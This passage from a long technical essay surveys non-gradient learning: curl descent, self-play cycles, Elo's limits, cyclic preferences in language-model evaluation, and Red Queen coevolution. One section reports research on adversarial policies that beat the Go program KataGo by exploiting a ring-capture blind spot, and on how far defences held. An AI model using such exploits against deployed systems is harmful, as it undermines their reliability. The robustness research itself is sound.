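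Ran (2026), in *Endogenous Regime Switching Driven by Scalar-Irreducible Learning Dynamics*, instead classifies most machine learning, including reinforcement learning, as ordered by a single function. The definition requires only that the function never increase along trajectories. Any constant function meets this requirement, so the definition as stated excludes nothing. Even if we require the function to fall, it may be unrelated to the learner's task. In the example above, p itself falls steadily while the reward gets worse.

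### Curl descent

*Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic, 2025) studies a learner in which some weights change in the wrong direction. The motivation comes from biology, where some synapses follow a Hebbian rule, growing stronger when the neurons on both sides are active together, and others follow the opposite, anti-Hebbian rule. The paper also shows that even a purely Hebbian rule generally has non-gradient terms in a network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, but that these terms can vanish if the inhibitory neurons receive no outside input.

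In the main model, a student network learns to copy a teacher network with fixed random weights. Both are linear, with M inputs, N hidden neurons and one output. The loss is half the mean squared difference between their outputs. Curl descent calculates the ordinary gradient step but reverses its sign for all the outgoing weights of certain neurons, called rule-flipped neurons.

The flipped weights ascend the loss while the others descend it, so training the student is a zero-sum game between two groups of its weights. If a layer contains both groups, the updates have no Euclidean potential. For two readout weights, one flipped and one not, the cross-partials of the updates are equal in size and opposite in sign, as in the xy game.

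With a single input and a single hidden neuron, the student multiplies its input by w₁w₂, and the teacher multiplies it by s. Let E = s − w₁w₂ be the error and take s to be positive. If we flip the second weight, the motion is

w₁′ = w₂E
w₂′ = −w₁E.

The quantity w₁² + w₂² is then conserved, so the weights move around a circle. The loss ½E² changes at the rate −(w₂² − w₁²)E², compared with −(w₁² + w₂²)E² for ordinary gradient descent. The loss falls when |w₂| > |w₁| and rises when |w₁| > |w₂|.

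A circle contains solutions only if w₁² + w₂² is at least 2s. On larger circles, the weights settle at a solution where w₂ is larger than w₁ in absolute value. On smaller circles, the weights go around forever, and this motion is not a gradient flow under any metric. Ninou and colleagues put the boundary at w₁² + w₂² = s, but that circle contains no solution because w₁w₂ is at most ½s on it.

From any state, curl descent never lowers the loss faster than gradient descent, but it can finish sooner because it takes a different path. Suppose s = 1 and the student starts at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1.99. Gradient descent first heads almost straight for the origin, a saddle point, and slows down there. It takes about 6.4 time units to reduce the error from 4.98 to 0.02. Curl descent stays on its circle, well away from the origin, and takes about 0.8 units. But from w₁ = w₂ = ½, gradient descent converges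 while curl descent circles with a period of about 6.5.

### Stability and chaos in larger networks

In larger linear networks, stability again depends on a contest between the two layers. Let W₁ and W₂ be the weights into the hidden layer and the output, and let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with entries of −1 for flipped neurons and 1 for the rest. If E is now the vector of errors in the student's overall response to each input, it obeys

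E′ = −E(|W₂|²D₁ + W₁ᵀD₂W₁).

A solution is stable if the symmetric matrix in brackets has no negative eigenvalues.

Suppose we flip all the weights into the hidden layer. With random weights of the size Ninou and colleagues use, |W₂|² is close to 1, so these weights raise the error at a rate of about 1. The readout weights lower it at a rate of at least (1/√c − 1)², where c = M/N is the number of inputs per hidden neuron and is less than 1. The error therefore falls overall if c is less than ¼. When only some of these weights are flipped, Ninou and colleagues report a limit on c of about 0.3 that depends only weakly on the fraction flipped. The fraction matters much more for readout weights, and solutions lose stability if more than half of them are flipped.

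They simulated students with 220 neurons, rescaling each layer's weights after every pass through the data to keep their overall size constant. Beyond the stability limit, flips in the hidden layer made the weights fluctuate chaotically and kept the test error high. With flips in the readout layer, the error rose sharply after a perturbation of 10⁻¹⁵ from an unstable solution, then fell again as the weights reached another solution that was stable. Instability at one solution therefore didn't prevent the student from learning.

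Ninou and colleagues then trained students with a nonlinear response (tanh), 100 inputs and 10 hidden neurons. Flipping only one of the 1,010 weights, in the readout layer, made learning faster than with gradient descent. The advantage was significant with 500 or more training examples. It shrank as more readout weights were flipped, but persisted with up to half of them flipped. It disappeared when the teacher's weights were large enough to make the task hard for both methods.

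These tasks were small and artificial, and the comparison was plain gradient descent. The loss was lower by the end, but it could rise during training, and no theorem guarantees that it eventually falls. In the two-weight example, the loss keeps oscillating on small circles, so even its average over a long enough period need not improve.

### Turning while the error falls

In curl descent, the non-gradient part of the update can raise the loss. Niu and colleagues designed a rule whose rotational part doesn't affect the instantaneous rate at which the loss falls. The rule trains a physical network that divides a fixed amount of flow among its outputs. A controller converts the output error e into a signal, and the network's response to that signal changes the outputs.

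The response is a symmetric matrix K with no negative eigenvalues. If the controller feeds back each of K's modes with a nonnegative gain, the combined response is also symmetric, and the parameters follow a preconditioned gradient flow of the squared error.

The controller adds an antisymmetric term of strength Ω to make the error rotate. Rotation requires at least two independent errors, and therefore at least three outputs, because the total flow is fixed and the errors sum to zero. For one training example with three outputs, the error again follows a linear spiral, with eigenvalues −α ± iΩ, and ½|e|² falls at the rate α|e|² for any Ω.

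With finite steps, turning does affect the loss. Niu and colleagues compared a straight step of size η with the average result of turning left and turning right. To second order, turning changes the mean loss by η²Ω²Q, where

Q = (1/2N)(|G|² − e·H).

Here N is the number of training examples, G is the sideways change in the outputs per unit of turning, and H measures how the outputs curve along that path. The sideways displacement always adds to the loss, so turning helps only if the curvature moves the outputs toward their targets enough to outweigh that increase.

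Comparing these two terms for a single training example correctly predicted the sign of Q for the whole dataset in 97.1% of 1,000 test configurations. Turning never helped when the network initially spread its flow evenly, but it helped in 94.5% of cases when the flow was most concentrated on a few routes.

Despite these local gains, learners that turned only when the curvature test favoured it finished 30 passes through the data with a higher mean loss than learners that never turned. The gap was 0.0080 when they took smaller steps to leave room for possible turns, and 0.0050 when they took full steps whenever they were not turning. The full steps took the learners to states from which ordinary steps made less progress, which cancelled 93% of the reduction in loss that the full steps would otherwise have produced. Turning can help a learner avoid a saddle point, as in curl descent, but a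 turn that lowers the loss at one step may still lead to a worse path.

### Drift and optimal learning rules

A non-gradient path can also be the best one if something besides the learner moves its parameters. Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, ask which path minimizes the total cost

∫ [|θ′ − f(θ)|²/(2η) + kL(θ)] e^(−γt) dt.

Here θ is the learner's parameters, L is the loss, and f is a drift that moves the parameters even if the learner does nothing. The learner is penalized for high loss and for any motion that differs from the drift, and γ is now the rate at which it discounts future penalties. If there is no drift and the learner discounts heavily, the best path approaches gradient descent. Vastola and colleagues conclude that if the drift is not a gradient, the optimal learning rule is not a gradient either.

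For example, let L = ½(x² + y²) and let the drift be a rotation about the origin, w(−y, x). The optimal path obeys

x′ = −ρx − wy
y′ = wx − ρy,

with ρ = √(γ²/4 + ηk) − γ/2. This is exactly the linear spiral. The loss is the same all the way around a circle, so the learner gains nothing by resisting the rotation and spends all its effort moving inward.

If the minimum of the loss is not at the centre of the rotation, staying at the minimum requires constant effort against the drift, so the best resting point is a compromise between the two. With very little discounting and w² = ηk, it lies about halfway between them. The loss may also rise for a while along an optimal path. In an example without drift, Vastola and colleagues show such a path climbing out of a local minimum to reach a deeper one.

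The function that improves in these cases is the cost that remains along the best path from the current state. Without discounting, it falls steadily even while the loss rises. Where this remaining cost C is smooth, the optimal motion is

θ′ = f(θ) − η∇C.

The learner's own contribution is therefore still a gradient step, on C instead of L, and any part of the motion that is not the gradient of a potential comes from the drift. But to calculate C, the learner would need to know the drift and the loss at points it has not yet visited.

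## Transitive and cyclic skill in self-play

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself. Each new version trains until it beats the latest one, then becomes the next opponent. Self-play has produced very strong programs for chess and Go. But in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out that it relies on the assumption that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier versions, which is false in rock-paper-scissors.

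In their disc game, each player is a point in a disc, and player v beats player w by the margin v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. If a player at v takes small steps that most increase its margin over its current self, it moves in the direction (v₂, −v₁). This is at right angles to the line from the centre, so the player circles at a constant distance r, as in the xy game. After it has turned through an angle t, its margin over its starting version is r² sin t, so it loses to that version during the second half of each lap, even though every step improves on the one before.

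### Ratings plus cycles

Here, a game is transitive if each player has a rating f and the margin between any two players is the difference in their ratings. Self-play then improves the single function f, whichever opponent a player trains against. In a cyclic game, each player's margins against all the others average to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

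Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, had already shown how to calculate the transitive and cyclic parts from a table of pairwise results, even if some pairs never met. They choose the ratings whose differences fit the margins with the least total squared error, and the remainder is the cyclic part. The same least-squares method split games into potential and harmonic parts, but here it is applied to players instead of action profiles. If every pair has met equally often, a player's rating is its average margin against all players, with its margin against itself counted as zero.

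Suppose A beats B by 3, B beats C by 3, and A and C draw. The average margins give ratings of 1, 0 and −1.

| Pair | Margin | Rating difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C over A | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 18 | 6 | 12 |

Ratings explain one third of the squared margins. They predict that A's biggest win will be against C, but that match is a draw. The table has a large cyclic part even though the players' wins do not form a cycle.

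The size of the cyclic part depends on how we measure margins. Jiang and colleagues compared six films using Netflix ratings. The cyclic part made up 0.30 of the squared margins when they counted only which film each viewer preferred, and 0.77 when they used the difference in stars. They report 1.15 for the ratio of stars, but a least-squares fit with consistent weights cannot leave more than 1, because setting every rating to zero would leave exactly 1. When they checked the films three at a time, the cyclic part outweighed the difference in ratings for only one pair, *Witness* and *October Sky*. Those two films had almost equal ratings, so even a small cycle makes their order unreliable.

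### What Elo reports and hides

Arpad Elo's chess rating system converts rating differences into probabilities of winning. On the usual scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins 76% of the time, and one rated 400 points higher wins 91%. If three players are spaced 200 points apart and follow this rule exactly, their margins above 50% are 26, 26 and 41 percentage points. The first two margins don't sum to the third, so the decomposition finds a cyclic part of about 1.3% even though the ratings predict every win probability exactly. Using the logarithm of the odds as the margin removes this cyclic part.

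A single rating summarizes how a player does against a particular pool of opponents, but it doesn't show who beats whom. In rock-paper-scissors, all three strategies get the same Elo rating, so Elo predicts an even match between any two of them, even though one always beats the other.

The makeup of the pool can also change the ranking. Adding two copies of C to the earlier example makes A's average margin 0.6 and B's 1.2. B now ranks above A, although A beats B and loses to nobody. Elo ratings fitted to a full round-robin have the same problem, because they rank players by their total number of wins.

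*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that real games violate the model behind Elo, yet Elo and similar systems predicted the next result better than more complex ones in chess, Go, tennis, StarCraft and several other games. These games may still have cycles, because a simpler model has fewer numbers to estimate and so can predict better even when it leaves out a real feature of the game.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

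Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that cycles disappear as players improve in most games people enjoy. If they are right, self-play would be safe for strong programs in those games. They picture each game as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of cycling. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is widest at intermediate skill, where many styles of play counter one another, and narrows again as skill starts to matter more than style.

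"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that long cycles exist. The proof uses strategies that identify themselves through their opening moves. Each strategy then looks up whether it should win or lose against this opponent and plays accordingly. If each player can send n bits before the result is settled, any table of wins and losses between 2ⁿ strategies is possible. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. But no one would play these strategies to win, and the proof does not show where cycles occur among ordinary players.

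To measure width, Czarnecki and colleagues find a Nash equilibrium of the table of results and put every strategy it uses into the first cluster. They then remove those strategies and repeat. When there are several equilibria, they choose the one that spreads its probability most evenly. In the example with A, B and C, this equilibrium gives A and C equal probability, so the first cluster contains A and C and the second contains only B. C ranks above B despite losing to it by 3, because the method ranks clusters rather than individual strategies.

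The clusters were largest at middling skill in all nine games they measured:

- tic-tac-toe, and a version in which completing a line loses
- Connect Four
- Hex on a 3×3 board
- Go and Quoridor, each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards
- StarCraft II, using 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's program AlphaStar

This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the sampling of board-game agents builds in some of the narrowing at the top. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 agents per game, most of which searched a fixed number of moves ahead and played randomly if the search did not reach the end of the game. Deeper searchers play randomly less often, so they differ less from one another, and the researchers removed duplicates. In tic-tac-toe, a search nine moves deep always reaches the end, so all 50 copies of that agent play identically. For StarCraft, the researchers caution that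 their result describes AlphaStar's agents, each trained to beat earlier ones, and not necessarily the game.

### Populations and leagues

The hypothesis suggests training against a population that covers the styles at the current level of skill. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest sampled strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size that varied by game, almost all runs reached the best strategies. In the disc game, no population size prevented cycling.

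Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles in 2017. The method finds a Nash equilibrium among the agents trained so far, trains a new agent against that mixture, and adds it to the population. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, the new agent learns to play paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is pure paper, so the next agent learns scissors. The equilibrium of all three is an equal mixture that no strategy beats, so training stops, whereas self-play would go from scissors back to rock.

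Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a variant that encourages diversity. It trains each agent in the equilibrium only against opponents that the agent already beats or ties. In two games about dividing limited resources between battlefields, this variant did better than the original method, and both did much better than self-play. Training against a plain average of the population worked about as well as training against its equilibrium.

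Suppose the population plays a fixed rival population and each side chooses its best mixture of members. Even in a cyclic game, adding an agent, as these methods do, can raise the payoff that the first side can guarantee but cannot lower it, because that side need not use the new agent. The guaranteed payoff also wouldn't fall if we added useless agents, so the fact that it never falls does not show that training is making progress.

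AlphaStar trained in a league that included exploiters, agents meant to find weaknesses in the others. Czarnecki and colleagues interpret the exploiters as a way to cover the cycles around the current skill level.

### Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether cycles disappear at the highest levels of play. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could otherwise only play ordinary moves. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

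The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

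Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals and would easily beat those amateurs, so the adversary, KataGo and the amateurs form a cycle that spans almost the whole range of human and machine skill. If the adversary beat KataGo 97.3% of the time and the other two results were certain, the equilibrium would use each of the three players about a third of the time. Czarnecki and colleagues' method would then put an amateur in the same top cluster as KataGo.

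Wang and colleagues present this as a conflict with the spinning-top hypothesis. The hypothesis could still hold if KataGo is far from perfect play. A perfect Go strategy cannot lose a match in which each player takes both colours, so it cannot be part of a cycle of wins. But then a program can be superhuman without having reached the narrow part of the top, and its developers cannot use the hypothesis to determine when self-play has become safe. Also, none of the board-game agents used as evidence for the hypothesis had trained to exploit a particular opponent.

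KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its self-play games from positions with rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a later version that searched 32 positions per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions with this defence and one they had trained themselves through nine alternating rounds of attack and defence.

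| Defence | New attack | KataGo's positions per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | gives up no ring; tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

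Skill was partly transitive across the nine rounds. With enough search, each defender usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and adversaries generally beat earlier defenders. But the separately trained adversary beat the final defender after using less than 5% as much computation. Beating every past opponent is therefore stronger evidence of progress than beating the latest one, but it does not show that a program is hard to exploit.

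Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, and ring attacks still worked. Having ruled out the network design, they suggest that self-play is the likely cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. They did not test this by training a comparable program without self-play.

### Cyclic preferences among language models

People often compare language models by choosing the better of two answers. A group's choices can form a cycle even if each person is consistent, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A.

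*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. Even in the most favourable case, however, its lower bound on the probability of a cycle reaches 50% only at about 450 answers with three voters, and at about 126 million with ten. A cycle among poor answers also does not matter if one answer beats all the others.

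Measured cycles need to be compared with chance, because three equally good models that meet once per pair will form a cycle a quarter of the time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes this comparison using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. It drops ties and pairs with few votes, which leaves 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Ratings account for 31 of the 74 dimensions and cycles for the other 43, so random errors of equal size on every pair would be 58% cyclic on average.

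The observed cyclic share was larger than in almost all of 2,000 simulations in which ratings explained everything except sampling noise (p = 0.008). The cycles therefore appear real, but they are small. Ratings lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, by the paper's estimate. For evenly matched models, this is like predicting a 50% chance of winning when the true chance is 52%. Differences in who voted on each pair, or on which questions, could also produce a misfit of this size.

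*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports much larger numbers for a model trained to predict human preferences. For each question, the model compared 20 answers, five from each of four language models. Its preferences contained a cycle for 57% of questions, with almost 19 million cycles in total. That total is misleading because one reversed result can create many cycles. Reversing only the result between the best and worst of 20 perfectly ordered answers creates 262,143 cycles, so about 72 such reversals would account for all 19 million. The cycles may also be the model's errors rather than disagreements among people.

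Language models that act as judges can also have cyclic preferences. *ELSPR* (2025) cites findings of significant non-transitivity in GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and says that trying six prompts helped only a little. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests for non-transitivity by having a judge compare three models' answers to the same instruction. A cycle in one judge's choices cannot come from averaging different people's rankings. Such cycles can make a model's leaderboard rank depend on which models it is compared with.

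### Training toward an equilibrium of preferences

The usual way to train a language model on human preferences is to fit a reward to each answer and have the model maximize it. The reward works like an Elo rating, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, instead treats training as a game between two models, each trained to produce the answer people prefer. At equilibrium, no other model's answers would beat either model's more than half the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) relates this to maximal lotteries, a voting rule that chooses a probability distribution over options instead of a single winner.

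Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. If training data cover all pairs equally, A gets the highest reward because it beats B by a large margin. A model that maximizes reward always answers A, although 60% of people prefer C. At equilibrium, a model answers C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each. No other answer or mixture beats this mixture, but people sometimes receive B, even though 90% of them prefer A to B. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes the same contrast between choosing the answer with the best average result and choosing an equilibrium.

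The Arena votes suggest that replacing ratings with an equilibrium would change little in comparisons of whole models. Averaging over many questions could hide stronger cycles on individual questions, where Nash learning would matter more. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) trains language models using separate rating and cyclic parts, but its cyclic test data were deliberately constructed, so they do not show how common cycles are.

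Preference games are zero-sum apart from a constant, so two models that learn by exponential weights would circle the equilibrium. Nash learning usually adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the game has a unique equilibrium with this penalty, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty to train image generators. The penalty can damp the rotation, much as a gradient penalty does in the Dirac-GAN, but it also moves the equilibrium toward the reference model's answers. If the penalty is strong, the models may therefore settle on answers that lose to others in a direct vote.

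## Red Queen dynamics and absolute progress in coevolution

The last version of KataGo trained against attacks could usually beat its earlier adversaries but lost to a new one. A similar problem arises in coevolution, where species evolve in response to one another. If predators and prey both improve, each may be no more successful than before, but the same is true if both keep returning to earlier traits. Success against current opponents therefore can't show absolute progress, meaning improvement that also holds against other opponents.

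Biologists call continual coevolution Red Queen dynamics, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must keep running just to stay where she is.

### Van Valen's extinction data

The biologist Leigh Van Valen introduced the idea in 1973 to explain a pattern in the fossil record. He collected the lifespans of 25,000 taxa (groups of related organisms, such as genera and families). Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* gives the example of brachiopods, a kind of shelled sea animal. Of 180 extinct brachiopod families that lasted at least 10 million years, only four lasted more than 250 million.

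When Van Valen plotted the logarithm of the number of surviving taxa against age, the points fell close to a straight line. According to *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, a straight line means that the risk of extinction is the same at every age. A line that steepens with age means that older taxa are at greater risk, and one that flattens means that they are at lower risk. For the brachiopods, a constant risk would halve the number of surviving families about every 44 million years.

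The risk of extinction does differ between groups. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Occam's Typewriter, 2010) gives the example of early trilobites, which died out at about twice the rate of later ones.

It is surprising that extinction risk does not fall with age, because older taxa have had more time to adapt. Van Valen proposed that a species' surroundings get worse at a constant average rate because they consist largely of other species that are also adapting. He assumed that this competition is zero-sum, so one species' gain is a loss to others. *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy* argues that selection maximizes the energy a population has for expansion, but only locally. Each species can therefore improve on its own objective while the total energy stays fixed. The hypothesis allows species to improve over time, as Occam's Typewriter points out.

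Changes in climate that affected old and young taxa equally would produce a straight survivorship curve even if no species ever adapted to another, so a straight curve does not show that other species cause the extinctions. Digital Atlas of Ancient Life favours this kind of explanation, which Anthony Barnosky named the Court Jester. It notes that lions and hyenas have lived together for about 3 million years with little change in the form of either.

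The line is not always straight, either. *The Red Queen Revisited* (Finnegan, Payne and Wang, 2008) found that extinction risk varied with age among the youngest marine genera, though not among older ones. *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory* (Johnson, 2025) argues that the Red Queen hypothesis is compatible with a higher risk for young species, for example because they occupy small areas. If the hypothesis fits both straight and curved lines, survivorship data can't test it well. Experiments and observations over shorter periods give better evidence of Red Queen dynamics.

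### Fluctuation, escalation and chase

*Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three forms of Red Queen dynamics by the kind of selection and the genetics of the evolving traits.

In the fluctuating form, a parasite must match its host's type, and a few genes determine the types. Parasites that match the most common hosts spread, which gives rare hosts an advantage until they become common. With two types on each side, this is Matching Pennies, with the parasite as the player who wins when the coins match. No type stays best for long, so no progress accumulates. *Red Queen dynamics in multi-host and multi-parasite interaction system* (Rabajante, Tubay and colleagues, 2015) describes the result as endless switching between dominant types, with no optimum.

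In the escalatory form, the outcome depends on which side has more of a trait. For example, some newts carry a poison, and the garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance to it. Each side gains by exceeding the other, so new mutations spread through the whole population one after another. Progress here means that later newts are more poisonous and later snakes more resistant. The race can end at an equilibrium or with one side's extinction. It can also reverse if extreme traits reduce survival or reproduction, although biologists have documented few such reversals.

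In the chase form, the exploiter must again match its victim, but in a complex trait that can change in many directions. The victim evolves away and the exploiter follows. For example, the bill shapes of crossbills, birds that eat pine seeds, track the shapes of lodgepole pine cones. Both sides keep producing new forms, but these count as progress only if they would also do better against opponents they have not met.

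### When traits cycle

In 1995, Ulf Dieckmann, Paul Marrow and Richard Law modelled a predator and its prey, each with one evolving trait that affected how easily the predator caught the prey. The model had three possible outcomes: the predator died out, both traits settled at fixed values, or both traits cycled forever. Cycling required a predator of intermediate efficiency and prey that evolved fast enough.

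A simpler model, with fixed population sizes, shows why the prey's speed matters. Let x be the prey's trait and y the predator's. The predator hunts best when y equals x, and the prey pays a cost for any x other than 0. If each trait climbs its own species' payoff, then

x′ = k₁[b(x − y)E − cx]
y′ = k₂g(x − y)E, with E = e^(−(x−y)²/2).

Here k₁ and k₂ are the speeds at which prey and predator evolve, b is the harm from predation, c is the cost of an unusual trait, and g is the predator's gain from hunting. All are positive. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where the Jacobian has rows (k₁(b − c), −k₁b) and (k₂g, −k₂g). Its determinant is k₁k₂cg, which is always positive, so the equilibrium is unstable when the sum of the diagonal entries is positive:

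k₁(b − c) > k₂g.

For the traits to cycle, the prey must gain more from being different than it loses to costs, and it must evolve fast enough relative to the predator. For b = 2 and c = g = 1, the traits cycle if the prey evolves faster than the predator and spiral in to equilibrium if it evolves more slowly. The traits stay bounded because the cost limits the prey's trait and the predator's trait follows the prey's. With only two traits and no stable equilibrium, they must therefore approach a limit cycle.

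During a cycle, the prey evolves away from the predator until the cost stops it. When the predator catches up, being slightly different no longer helps, and the cost pulls the prey back toward 0. The prey is then on the other side of the predator, and predation pushes it further that way. *Eco-evolutionary Red Queen dynamics regulate biodiversity in a metabolite-driven microbial system* (Bonachela, Wortel and Stenseth, 2017) describes the same change of sign in coevolutionary oscillations, where one species' evolution reverses the direction of selection on another. Each species always evolves in the direction that increases its own payoff, yet both traits keep returning to earlier values.

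### Time-shift experiments

A time-shift experiment tests organisms against opponents from their past, present and future. In an arms race, parasites infect past hosts best and future hosts worst. In a cycle, their success rises and falls as the time gap between parasite and host grows.

The two patterns can look the same over short periods. Suppose hosts and parasites each have two types, and parasites infect only hosts of the matching type. The share of each type swings between 20% and 80%, with the parasites a quarter of a cycle behind the hosts. If the hosts come from a fraction s of a cycle after the parasites, the chance of infection, averaged over a full cycle, is

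½ − 0.09 sin(2πs).

This chance is 59% for hosts from a quarter of a cycle earlier, 50% for contemporary hosts and 41% for hosts from a quarter of a cycle later, a decline that an arms race would also produce. Only a longer shift reveals the cycle, with the chance back down to 41% for hosts from three quarters of a cycle earlier. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* also warns that fluctuating selection can look directional over short periods.

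Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues ran a time-shift experiment in 2007 with organisms from a natural pond. Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* leave dormant eggs in the mud, and the bacterium that infects them leaves spores, so dated layers of sediment preserve both. They hatched water fleas from different layers and exposed them to parasites from the same layer, an older one and a newer one. On average, parasites from the same layer infected best. In an arms race the newest parasites would have infected best, so this result is evidence for fluctuation. But the harm the parasites did to infected hosts rose steadily over the years, so one trait of a parasite can fluctuate while another changes in a single direction.

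The form of coevolution can also change over time. Brockhurst and colleagues describe experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage, a virus that infects it. At first the bacteria became more resistant and the phages more infectious. Later, new types kept replacing old ones, but overall resistance and infectivity stopped rising, probably because resistance increasingly reduced the bacteria's fitness. In nutrient-rich liquid, the same bacteria and phages escalate. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more, types replace one another from the start without this escalation.

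### Measuring progress in artificial coevolution

Researchers who run coevolution on a computer can save every generation and test any two against each other. In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller used such tests to plot how each generation performed against its opponents' ancestors, and called the results CIAO plots, for "current individual versus ancestral opponents". The master tournament, which Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano introduced in 1998, also tests each generation against opponents from later generations.

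Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, use such tests to separate three kinds of progress:

- Local progress is improvement against current opponents.
- Historical progress is improvement against earlier opponents.
- Global progress is improvement against all opponents, including ones never met.

A CIAO plot can show historical progress but not global progress. A master tournament can provide evidence of global progress, but all its opponents come from the same run, so opponents from separate runs give a stricter test.

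Simione and Nolfi say that the most common result of earlier experiments was a cycle. In their example, one population switches between strategies A and D, and the other between B and C. A beats B, C beats A, D beats C and B beats D. This is Matching Pennies again, and the results of a master tournament between the two populations would form a checkerboard. In an arms race, the results would instead change gradually from the corner where late predators meet early prey to the opposite corner.

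Simione and Nolfi tried to prevent such cycles in simulated robots. Predators scored more the sooner they touched their prey, and a prey's score was 1 minus the predator's. The two populations, each with 80 robots, took turns evolving. Ten robots at a time evolved for 100 generations against ten chosen opponents. The evolved robots then joined the original 80 in a test against all 80 opponents, and the best 80 of these 90 survived. This removed robots that had improved against their training opponents but become worse against the rest.

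After 150,000 generations, predators scored about 0.25 against contemporary prey but 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Prey scored about 0.75 against contemporary predators and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000. The predators' score against contemporary prey fell over the run even though they had become more capable, because the prey had improved more.

Against opponents from the final generation, predators kept improving until about generation 80,000 and prey until about generation 120,000. A version without the extra test showed no lasting historical or global progress, although its robots kept adapting to their current opponents. Robots from the full method also did better against robots from this simpler version than against those from their own method. Each version had only five runs, but this comparison between runs is good evidence that the improvement was not limited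 to familiar opponents.

### Side effects of an arms race

Simione and Nolfi built a test of generality into selection. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (Wagner, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) examines whether general ability can also arise without such a test. The researchers used Avida, a computer world in which small programs move around, eat and reproduce with random mutations. A program becomes a predator if it evolves an instruction to attack others and makes a kill. The researchers ran 30 trials in which predators could evolve and 30 in which they could not, each lasting about 19,500 prey generations.

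Prey that evolved with predators based 9.4% of their actions on sensory information, compared with 5.0% for prey that evolved alone. They also tried a wider range of behaviour, measured by how often they moved and turned. Attacks on the evolving prey fell by about a third over the trials, including during a long period when the prey's use of sensory information barely changed. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the prey had found better but no more complex ways to escape, and call this a strategy chase.

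In time-shift tests, predators from the middle of each trial attacked early prey most and late prey least. An arms race would produce this pattern, but the researchers found no sign of one in movement. A steady trend in a time-shift experiment therefore shows improvement without identifying which trait escalates, if any does.

The strongest evidence of absolute progress comes from a test in which Wagner and colleagues made prey from the two kinds of trial compete for food without predators present. A typical population that had evolved with predators won 23.5 of its 30 contests, while a typical population that had evolved alone won 7. The prey that had evolved with predators had apparently reused their skills at detecting and avoiding predators to find food. When the researchers stopped them from sensing food, their fitness fell by almost 10%, whereas doing the same to the other prey had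 little effect. However, all the prey started out moving randomly, so the experiment shows that coevolution can build basic skills but not that it would keep improving advanced ones.

### Language models and Core War

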